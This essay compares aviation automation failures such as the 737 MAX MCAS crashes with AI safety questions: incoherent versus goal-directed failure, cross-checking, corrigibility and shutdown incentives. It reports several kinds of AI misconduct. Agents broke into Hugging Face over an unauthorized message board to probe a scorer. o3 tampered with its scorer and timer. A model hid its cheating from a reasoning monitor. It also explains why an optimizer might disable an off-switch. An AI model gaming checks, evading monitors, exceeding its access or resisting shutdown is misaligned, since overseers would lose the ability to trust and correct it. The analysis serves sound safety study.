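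Sohl-Dickstein answered that a model with high variance and tiny bias would be much better to have. If it ever pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would differ between copies and from one time to another. He made an exception for models that people had trained on a bad goal.

The disagreement is partly about two kinds of consistency. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers conceded that the paper measures whether errors agree across separate runs, not whether the errors within a single run fit together. An agent could do something different in each run and still carry out a well-organized plan every time. David Johnston, a commenter who defended the paper, doubted that such a system would be stable. He argued that if it chose its goal afresh each time, it would be liable to change goals halfway through a long project and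 get nowhere. His argument is reasonable for projects that last for months, but it is less reassuring about harm that an agent could do in an afternoon.

Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can be optimal. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, because an opponent would exploit any pattern.

The critics also raised the case of an AI that pretends to be aligned. Sohl-Dickstein thought the measure would handle it, since such a system would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want and so show a large bias. But the bias would appear only after the AI stopped pretending. RobertM expects it to look friendly during the measurement, with a few scattered mistakes. The measure shares this weakness with Bostrom's accident statistics.

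A second LessWrong critic accepted the numbers about long reasoning but not the explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a longer one can make any of them look plausible. If so, answers would vary more after long reasoning no matter who was answering, because of the questions rather than the models. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. The critic concluded that the experiments are consistent with the researchers' account but don't establish it.

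RobertM accused the paper of emphasizing its results on model size selectively. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in its summary figure show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, and that the third is mixed. The clear links are in the survey and the small networks in the bowl, while the mixed result is for language models, the setting most people would want to know about. After these exchanges the researchers revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and calls the finding about long tasks their most robust.

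Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries instead that regulators might read the paper as advice to prevent accidents and think less about goals. She argues that the paper measures whether a model's answers are consistent, and that a consistent model can still undergo "epistemic drift", in which its answers move gradually further from the truth while it keeps passing its checks.

This doesn't describe the formula quite fairly, because bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. A drifting model would show up as biased if someone had the right answers to compare it with. But outside a benchmark, as the researchers acknowledge, those answers are often unavailable. Kinne's evidence is also weaker than her argument. She cites a study of AI medical devices which found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization, but a device that fails so soon may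 never have worked properly, rather than having drifted. She has also founded a venture that sells a way of detecting drift, so she has an interest in the problem being serious.

### How the measure would classify MCAS

Kinne's description of a system that is consistent with itself and out of touch with the world fits MCAS better than it fits most language models. On Lion Air flight 610, the right response to the false reading was no command, but MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times, each time at 0.27 degrees per second. In the paper's terms, bias² is 0.27², or about 0.073, and the variance and incoherence are both 0. The movements differed in length only because the captain interrupted most of them.

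By this measure, the crash was about as coherent as a failure can be. The paper associates consistent errors with misalignment and inconsistent ones with industrial accidents, so it would class MCAS with misalignment even though MCAS had no goal. The same would be true of a thermostat whose thermometer always reads five degrees low.

| Case | Error | Incoherence | Pursuit of a wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
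| MCAS with a false high reading | Large | 0 | No |
| A planner that always follows the same wrong objective | Large | 0 | Yes |
| A coding agent that passes a test in half its runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | Probably not |
| An agent that carries out a harmful plan in 1 run of 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Possibly, in that run |

Whether MCAS's errors count as variance also depends on what one holds fixed. Hägele and colleagues repeat the same question, which for MCAS corresponds to repeating the same sensor reading. If one instead averaged over all 737 MAX flights, almost all of which had working sensors, MCAS's average behaviour would be very nearly right, and its rare errors would count as almost pure variance.

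The "industrial accident" in *The Hot Mess of AI* differs from an accident in control automation. The distracted power-plant operator might do the job properly on a second attempt, and the average of several attempts would probably be better still. Neither retrying nor averaging would have helped on flight 610, because thirty-two copies of the original control law, all reading the same bent or miscalibrated vane, would have given identical commands. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect future AI failures to resemble the MAX crashes, and the crashes aren't evidence against the paper.

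### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into a real company during an evaluation of their hacking skills, something neither a fixed rule nor a distracted operator would do. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked a few days earlier. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

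In August, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a study of the agents' conduct, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

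The attack by 700 agents with a shared message board is much better evidence about misaligned optimizers than any plane crash. The agents could choose among many actions, and hundreds of them chose steps that served a goal nobody had given them. In the two-term model, an investigator could recognize this kind of early case, but it would not stand out in the yearly total. The attack also counts against the idea that failures on long tasks will mostly be nonsense, because hundreds of agents took steps that served the same goal.

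The formula gives an ambiguous result. If the right behaviour was to stay out of the attack and 700 of 1,200 agents joined it, the incoherence is 500 / 1,200, or about 0.42, meaning somewhat more of the error comes from bias than from variance. But the formula assumes separate runs, and these agents were in contact, so some may have joined because others had. *The Hot Mess of AI* tested models one at a time, so it provides little evidence about whether communication makes a group more consistent than its members would be alone.

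The 700 agents took part in one evaluation and influenced one another, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 700, as with two crashes involving the same control law. It came to light because the agents attacked a company that noticed, and it doesn't show how often agents do something similar on a smaller scale.

METR's judgement about motive matters most for the comparison with Bostrom, and it is the hardest part to be sure of. An interest in the scorer makes sense for a system that training has rewarded for high scores, since knowing how the scorer works helps it score well, and that would connect the incident with reward hacking. However, learning how a scorer works is not yet cheating it, and METR thought that stealing the answers was not the main purpose. Investigators also have to infer motive from what agents do and write, and agents may not describe their reasons accurately.

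Even if METR is right, the goal may not have been stable. An agent whose goal involves the scorer during an evaluation may have no such goal when it is booking flights or repairing software. Bostrom's argument requires a goal that persists across situations and as the system becomes more capable. One incident in one kind of test can't establish that. It also doesn't settle whether such agents would resist being shut down, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

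OpenAI could test some of this by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and telling the agents at the start exactly how the scorer works. If their only goal was to understand the scorer, they would have no further reason to break in anywhere. If their goal was a higher score, they would use the information and perhaps look for a way to influence the scorer. If they kept attacking outside systems with nothing left to learn and no score to gain, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal that didn't depend on the test.

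## What cross-checking achieves against faults and against optimization

Both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had a working angle-of-attack sensor on the side opposite the faulty one, but the original MCAS did not use it. Comparing the two sensors is the obvious fix, and people looking for lessons for AI in the crashes usually start there. How well this lesson applies to AI depends on whether anything selects for errors that the check misses.

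### The 5.5-degree comparison

The redesigned MCAS reads both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. According to the FAA, Boeing chose this limit because two healthy sensors seldom agree exactly. Their mechanical and electrical parts have tolerances, and the air can briefly meet the two sides of the fuselage at different angles. A much lower limit would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a much higher one would let larger errors through. Boeing also added a filter that uses the middle of several values, in case the comparison misses a faulty signal that swings back and forth.

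A vane that reads 5° too high still passes the cross-check. The redesign reduces the harm such an error could do by limiting repeated commands and how far they can move the stabilizer.

When the sensors disagree, the software switches MCAS off without having to work out which one is right. It also shows the crew a message, SPEED TRIM FAIL, which requires no action. This is safe because airline flights rarely reach the conditions in which MCAS is needed. If an aircraft needed the function all the time, switching it off would be dangerous, and designers would want at least a third sensor to settle the disagreement.

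### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose that two sensors each fail on one flight in 1,000, independently of each other. Both then fail on the same flight once in 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, flights. Redundancy is attractive mainly because this multiplication seems to make two cheap sensors as reliable as a single sensor too good to build.

It stops working when failures share a cause. If β is the share of each sensor's failures that also disable the other, and p is the failure rate of one sensor, then

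rate of joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The sensors fail together about once in 10,000 flights, roughly 100 times as often as simple multiplication would suggest. Nearly all of these joint failures are common-cause failures, in which supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason. A third sensor would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too, since it would shrink only the second term. Halving β would cut the joint rate almost in half.

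Common causes of failure are worse than the formula suggests, because they often push both sensors to the same wrong reading. Two sensors that fail separately usually give different wrong readings, which a comparison can catch.

Redundancy can also make a function less available. With two sensors, at least one is faulty on about two flights in 1,000, so a function that switches off whenever they disagree will be unavailable about twice as often as one that depends on a single sensor. For MCAS, the benefit of redundancy outweighs this loss of availability.

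### Sensors that agree on a wrong answer

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany had leased from Air New Zealand took off from Perpignan, France, on a flight to check its condition before its return. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage before repainting it, without fitting the covers that Airbus's manual requires over the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight.

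The flight computers rejected any sensor whose reading differed too much from those of the other two. Two sensors had frozen and gave consistent readings, so the computers rejected the only one that worked.

Air traffic control had refused the crew the airspace they wanted for their tests, but they fitted some in on the way back to Perpignan. One was a check of the aircraft's protection against flying too slowly, which they tried at around 3,000 feet, far lower than they should have. The captain reduced power and raised the nose, expecting the software to intervene before the wing stalled. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control while trying to recover, and all seven people on board died. The French investigators' final report put the improvised test first among the causes, along with the fact that the crew didn't know the sensors had stopped working. Still, the vote left the computer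 no chance of using the one good sensor, while picking one of the three at random would have given it a one-in-three chance.

Sensors also seem to have erred in the same way on Gazpromavia flight 9608, a Sukhoi Superjet that crashed near Moscow on 12 July 2024 on a flight after maintenance. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's preliminary report, the aircraft's nose was 5° to 6° above the horizon at 5,000 feet. In level flight, that angle is about the same as the angle of attack. But one air-data computer gave an angle of attack of 10° to 11.5°, and the other gave 11° to 13.5°. Both were at least 4° too high, but they never differed by more than 3.5°, so a cross-check with a 5.5° limit on disagreement would not have flagged them.

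As the aircraft sped up and began to climb, its protection system lowered the nose to prevent what it measured as an excessive angle of attack. The elevators didn't respond when the crew tried to stop the descent, and all three people on board died. In its final report in 2025, the committee attributed the crash to incorrectly installed parts of the speed and angle-of-attack protection systems.

A source told the newspaper *Izvestia* that one engineer had fitted two of the aircraft's four sensors about 5° out of position. If that is right, the common cause was one person making the same mistake twice. Even comparing a misaligned sensor with a correct one would have shown a difference of only about 5°, which is also below the limit that Boeing chose for the MAX. (The Superjet has its own comparison logic, so this is only an indication of how small a deadly shared error can be.)

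### Faults that get past a comparison

Cross-checks can also fail when only one unit is faulty. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three angle-of-attack sensors and three units processing their data, and one of those units had been sending brief false spikes. *Single Event Upset*, a bulletin from SIDC, Belgium's centre for solar data, quotes the Australian investigators' conclusion that the accident resulted from this fault combined with a "design limitation" in the flight-control software.

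When a reading jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current readings. This dealt with a single spike, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. When this happened, they calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, even though they had correct data from the other two units throughout. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

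The most recent case is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air from Cancún to Newark with the autopilot on when it pitched down for four or five seconds. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). JetBlue traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, called ELACs. An early notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

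Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced it had found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, which engineers call a single event upset. Airlines had to replace the newest ELAC software with the previous version, or change the computers, on about 6,000 aircraft.

Space-weather researchers doubted that solar radiation was the cause. Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey told Space.com, in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. SIDC also found no burst of solar protons at the time. The large solar storm people remember from that autumn came almost two weeks after the flight.

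Airbus could be right about the weakness even if it is wrong about the source of the particle. The weakness would still matter, because cosmic rays arrive all the time and one could upset the software on an ordinary day. The official documents are more cautious than either account. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

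Redundancy should work especially well against single event upsets, since a particle that strikes one computer doesn't affect the others. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who worked on the A380's landing gear software, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Three channels can do the same calculation and vote, so two correct answers outvote a corrupted one. His team also kept three copies of each critical value, one with its 0s and 1s swapped, so the software could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

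Daniels suspects, though he says he is guessing, that the new ELAC software added functions that the other channels didn't cross-check, and that it lacked protections such as the triple copies. If he is right, the aircraft had the spare computer it needed, but the designers had left the new functions out of the cross-checking.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Identical computers running the same software share all its bugs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs to the same specification, then letting the programs vote on the output. If the teams' mistakes were independent, designers could multiply the programs' failure rates, as they did for sensors.

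John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, each designed to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a program they had checked with particular care.

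Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 130 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. Based on the same counts, three programs chosen at random and deciding by majority would have failed about 37 times, or about once if their failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 19, which is well worth having but far less than the factor of more than 600 expected from independent failures.

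Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so students who hadn't copied from one another still made some of the same mistakes. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer after rounding. Others overlooked a special case in which three points lie on one line. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes, but theirs would probably also have been concentrated in the hard parts.

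### Choosing by a checked score

Knight and Leveson's experiment used random tests, and none of the programs searched for inputs on which the others would fail. When an optimizer chooses the inputs, they are no longer random, because it compares many options and takes the one with the best score.

Suppose a system proposes several plans, a checker scores each one, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus the checker's error. Suppose both are independent and normally distributed across plans, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan chosen at random has an average error of 0, but the highest-scoring plan is usually both good and overrated. Because value and error vary equally, error makes up half of its score on average. With the same checker accuracy, the mean error is about 1.1 for the best-scoring of 10 plans and about 2.3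 for the best-scoring of 1,000.

A second check reduces the effect if its errors are different. The system now ranks the plans by the average of the two scores:

| Checks used to choose among 1,000 plans | Mean error of the winner | Mean true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two, with independent errors | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Two, with identical errors | 2.3 | 2.3 |

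Language models give some evidence on how independent such checks are in practice. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models and found that this reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Groups worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. But even separately pretrained members shared some errors, and the model in training learned to exploit them. The 27 programs also shared errors, but here the training process selected for answers that triggered them.

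Rare, large errors make selection more harmful than normally distributed errors do, since with the latter the winner's true value still rises as the system compares more plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 10 points to its score whatever its true value, as Feldt's evolved controllers did by overflowing a number in his simulator. With one check, the winner's mean true value is about 1.1 when the system compares 10 plans and 1.6 when it compares 100. With 1,000 plans it falls to about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits the bug, and that plan almost always wins.

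Averaging in a second check that lacks the bug helps only a little, because a plan that exploits the bug still gains 5 points. Discarding every plan on which the two checks differ by more than 5 points works much better, because it removes almost all the plans that exploit the bug and hardly any others. The 5.5° limit on the MAX works for the same reason. Comparing the checks does not catch a bug that both of them share.

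### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four versions of this effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

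In the regressional version, selecting for a high measurement also selects for error, as in the table above, and independent checks help predictably. In the extremal version, the measure follows the true value over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, where a hard search will end up. A second check helps if it stops following the true value in different cases from the first.

The causal version occurs when someone acts on a measure that doesn't produce the thing they want. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but practising basketball won't make someone taller. A second measure of the same kind may not help, because a system can raise two symptoms of success without causing success. In the adversarial version, an agent with its own goal learns how others use the measure and exploits it. A cross-check can then stop working because the agent has found out about it.

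### Searching for the shared failure

Pass-or-fail checks show most clearly why designers can't multiply failure rates here. Suppose each of two checks wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one bad plan in a million passes both. If a tenth of their errors are shared, it is about one in 10,000, as with the sensors. These are the chances that the checks miss one bad plan picked at random. An optimizer that keeps trying until something passes gets as many chances as it has plans:

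| Bad plans tried | Chance that at least one passes, independent errors | Chance that at least one passes, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The second check still helps, since it makes a successful search much longer. But the share of errors with a common cause rises above a tenth, because the checks remove the plans that fool only one of them. Nearly all the bad plans that remain exploit a weakness that both checks share. Ice got into two of XL Airways' three sensors by bad luck, while an optimizer would tend to find whatever has the same effect as the ice. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, just by keeping the plans that pass.

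The table assumes that the system tries plans at random. A system that learns from each rejection would need fewer attempts to get one accepted, and a system that searches for good plans, with many to choose from, might never submit a bad one.

### Making the reading false

In the cases so far, the checker's errors existed before the system made its choice. A system that tampers with a sensor causes the false reading itself, as the imagined optimizer does when it holds a lamp to the thermometer.

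Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues put both problems into one mathematical framework in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Every situation has a true reward and an observed reward, which can differ, and the agent learns only from the observed one. The agent could receive the same numbers whether a sensor happens to be wrong or the agent has altered it. Everitt and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the corruption, no way of learning can guarantee a good result. Any strategy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

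One proposed remedy for corrupted rewards is a form of cross-checking. The agent learns a situation's reward partly from other situations, as a person might ask sober friends whether a drug is good for him. If at most q sources are corrupt, 2q + 1 sources are enough, because the uncorrupted ones will always be in the majority. With one corrupt source, three are enough, the same number as an aircraft's voting channels.

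The guarantee depends on the limit q. Aircraft designers can estimate how often a second sensor will fail from its record and the ways it could break. But when the agent can influence the sources, q depends on what the agent does, and corrupting two out of three sources may be no harder than corrupting one.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. This would be strange in an aircraft's control system, but it can help when the highest score is the one most likely to be wrong, as in the example of 1,000 plans and a rare bug. Taking the highest-scoring plan gives a mean true value of about 1.0 and a 63% chance of carrying out a plan that exploits the bug. Picking at random from the top 100 raises the mean to about 1.2 and cuts that chance to about 1%.

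### Models that found the scorer

In several experiments, AI models have gained access to the programs that scored them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a mathematical operation, and the scorer checked the answer and timed the computation. Instead of writing the program, o3 searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the function that made the timer wait for the computation to finish.

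The correctness and speed checks both ran inside a process that o3 could change, so they shared a cause of failure that no table of accidental errors would include. They look like two separate checks, and a program that fails one by accident will often pass the other.

METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in all 21 runs. METR thought the rates might differ partly because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much that access mattered.

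*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of access to tests more directly. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. On one version of the software repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero. Because the tasks were impossible to pass honestly, these rates don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

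Adding a second check can backfire if the system also learns from that check. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) examined this in a model being trained on coding tasks. The model had learned tricks such as ending a program early so that the tests never ran. A weaker model monitored it and caught 95% of the main hacks when it could read the first model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but only 60% when it could see just the actions.

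The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention to cheat, and the monitor missed much of the cheating. The tests and the monitor had been fairly independent before the change, but training against both selected for behaviour that passed both, much as in the table of bad plans. The researchers recommended leaving the monitor out of the reward, even though this gives up an easy way to make the model behave better in the short run.

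### Which precautions carry over

When the system being checked is an optimizer, the checks must be independent of that system as well as of each other. On an aircraft, it is enough to keep one fault, such as washing the plane without covering its sensors, from affecting both sensors. With an optimizer, designers also have to consider whether it can see or alter both checks, or has learned from their results. Two reward models from different companies are a poor cross-check if the system is trained on feedback from both. A hidden test may be a good check, even on its own, if it never affects the reward.

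The safe response to disagreement also carries over, perhaps more easily than the check itself. If one vane reads 5° and the other 25°, Boeing's software stops rather than averaging them and trimming for 15°. A designer could similarly have an AI agent drop a plan when two checks differ widely and leave the decision to a person. As with MCAS, stopping does little harm only if the task can wait. The disagreements should also stay out of the agent's training signal, or it will learn which plans make the checks agree. This is how the warning disappeared in the experiment with the monitor.

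If an engineer has tested two sensors separately and has good reason to think they share few causes of failure, multiplying their failure rates gives an estimate of how rarely both will fail. Testing two checks on random plans gives no such estimate for plans chosen by an optimizer, so the multiplied failure rate should not be carried over to that case. A better test is to pay people, or train another model, to look for a bad plan that passes both checks, and to record how long the search takes. The result would be a number of attempts rather than a failure rate per flight, and it would go out of date whenever the system got better at searching.

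## What override design achieves, and when a system resists correction

When a cross-check misses an error, the remaining protection is usually a person who can step in. An override is anything that lets that person countermand or disconnect the automation. The 737 MAX had two overrides for MCAS, the trim switches and the cutout switches. The pilots of both fatal flights used at least one of these and still crashed, so some writers on AI cite the crashes as examples of a machine resisting correction.

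### The charge that MCAS fought its pilots

In *What are some good examples of incorrigibility*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone asked for real cases of an AI system interfering with attempts to correct it. A contributor called Shmi proposed MCAS, and mentioned having already written a post about it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. MCAS did a job that normally belongs to a pilot, pushing the nose down when the angle of attack is dangerously high, so it counts, at a stretch, as a specialized AI.
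2. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS did not disengage. It acted again, and kept doing so.
3. A corrigible system at least tolerates people's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
4. MCAS "fought" the people handling it, so it was not corrigible.

The third premise comes from *Corrigibility*, in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent by default has reasons to resist one. Thorstad (2026) lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

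Shmi's first premise has some support outside the forum. *Accidental autonomy* (2019), a University of York blog post, describes MCAS as autonomous in effect, whatever Boeing thought it was building, because it acted without involving the pilots. But a thermostat also acts without involving anyone, so this kind of autonomy is weak evidence of whether a machine will accept correction.

The second premise is true of the flight data, though Shmi is wrong that stopping MCAS meant disengaging the autopilot, which was already off.

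Shmi contrasts MCAS with a car's cruise control, which switches off when the driver brakes and returns to its set speed after the driver presses the accelerator and lets go. Shmi concludes that cruise control never overrides the driver, but returning to the set speed undoes what the driver did with the accelerator, much as MCAS undid the pilots' trim. Drivers don't mind, because they chose the speed, know the system is on, and can stop it with the brake, which they would reach for anyway. The main difference between the two systems is how easy they are to stop.

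Pulling back on the 737's control column operates a switch that normally stops the flight computer from trimming the nose down. According to the FAA, MCAS bypasses this switch when it is active. The bypass is necessary because MCAS is designed to make the column heavier while a pilot is pulling. So pulling back, the most natural response to a falling nose, didn't stop the trim, and the redesigned software keeps the bypass.

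The conclusion that MCAS was not corrigible is harder to support. MCAS did not resist being turned off. On the flight from Denpasar, the crew stopped its commands with the cutout switches and landed safely. It also did not deceive anyone. It came closest to violating the condition that a system preserve people's ability to correct it, because each nose-down movement left the pilots with less control. But the control law had no representation of the pilots or of how much control they had. It detected the release of a trim switch and then issued a command that Boeing's engineers had written.

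Shmi concedes that the definition is about programmers rather than pilots, and that MCAS would probably not have resisted a software update. That gives up most of the case, because Boeing could correct the system in the sense that Soares and colleagues meant. (The same software also appears as an example of an aligned system in *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*. The two readings don't conflict, since a system could share its operators' aims and still ignore their corrections.)

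The criticism of the override still holds. The machine undid the pilots' corrections, and they couldn't tell whether it was pursuing a goal or following a reset rule. An override has to work even for someone who doesn't know why the machine keeps acting. The trim switches didn't meet that requirement, because brief use of them allowed the machine to issue its next command.

### How Boeing changed the override

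The redesign left the switches in place but changed what the software does after a pilot uses them. Trimming now pauses MCAS without resetting it. Once the pilot releases the switches, MCAS can resume only if the measured angle is still high and rising, and it can carry out only the rest of the original command. MCAS can't command more than 2.5 degrees in total during one high-angle event. A new command requires the measured angle to fall well below the threshold and then rise above it again.

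Suppose a false high reading gets past the new sensor comparison, and the pilots trim back 1.5° after each full command of 2.5°. Under the original law, the stabilizer moves a net 1° nose-down each round, or 5° after five rounds. Under the new law there is only one round, so the stabilizer stops 1° nose-down.

When the high angle-of-attack event ends, MCAS removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilots last trimmed, so the stabilizer returns to where they put it.

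Boeing added a separate limit in case these rules fail. If the stabilizer moves a set amount from its position when MCAS first acted, the computer disables MCAS and the older speed trim function for the rest of the flight, so that the crew can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect the limit ever to operate.

Each flight control computer now also monitors the other's trim commands. If those commands differ from its own calculation for a total of one second, it takes over and blocks them. This guards against faults inside a computer without depending on how quickly a pilot notices them.

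After these changes, MCAS can still trim the aircraft wrongly, but no longer by more than the two pilots can counteract with the control column.

### An autopilot that gave way too easily

Automation can also give up control too easily. On 23 March 1994, the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong let his children sit at the controls while the autopilot flew. His teenage son held the control wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot gave up control of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, but kept control of the rest. A light came on, but no alarm sounded, and the pilots didn't notice until the aircraft was banking. They failed to recover the aircraft, and all 75 people on board died.

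A commenter in *What are some good examples of incorrigibility* cited the Aeroflot crash as a case of corrigibility bringing down an aircraft. The comment says that the autopilot switched off, but it disconnected only partly, which was worse because a complete disconnection would have been easier to notice. Shmi replied that the crew were used to Russian-designed aircraft, which gave audible warnings.

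The comment is right that yielding can be dangerous, but the autopilot yielded to pressure on the wheel when nobody in the cockpit was trying to correct anything. Corrigibility concerns interventions by the people responsible for a system. A machine that yields to anyone who pushes on the controls has a different and less useful property. A language model that follows instructions planted in a web page has much the same fault.

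The handover was also partial and silent. The pilots of flight 610 kept countering software they didn't know was there, and the Aeroflot crew didn't realize they had control of the roll. It would have helped both crews to know whether they or the automation had control.

### People who rarely intervene

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such handovers go badly. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators lose skill for lack of practice, but they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has happened.

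Watching doesn't keep people ready either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An operator who has just been called in also has to work out how the process has been behaving for the last hour, which someone controlling it by hand would already know, and the trouble gets worse in the meantime. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

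Her argument applies to supervisors of AI agents at least as well as to pilots. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's proposals is harmful. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and their record will look excellent until they approve the harmful proposal, the only one where their review mattered.

An override can also fail because the person is reluctant to use it. *What are some good examples of incorrigibility* describes an experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues in which 85 people could switch off a robot after interacting with it. They were more inclined to leave it on if it objected. The experimenters decided when the robot objected, so people's hesitation is not evidence about the robot's goals. But it suggests that a system able to choose its words might talk people out of switching it off, without tampering with the switch.

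### Why an optimizer might avoid shutdown

None of this requires a machine to have any incentive to stay on, but an optimizer may have one even without an instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's observation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose that finishing a task scores 100 points, being switched off first scores 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the machine off. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90. If it disables the switch, and the effort takes 1 point off its score, its expected score is 99.

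Giving the machine points for being switched off does not fully solve the problem. If it gets 50, leaving the switch alone is worth 95, still less than the 99 for disabling it. If it gets 150, it scores more by being off than by working, so it will try to get itself switched off. At exactly 100, it has no reason to disable the switch or to get itself switched off, but it also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks, which the definition of corrigibility requires. Soares and his co-authors examined several ways of building a shutdown button into a machine's objective, found none that met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

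The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version in 2024. If an agent's preferences satisfy six assumptions, it will act to prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and it will press the button itself when it prefers what it expects to happen after it is pressed.

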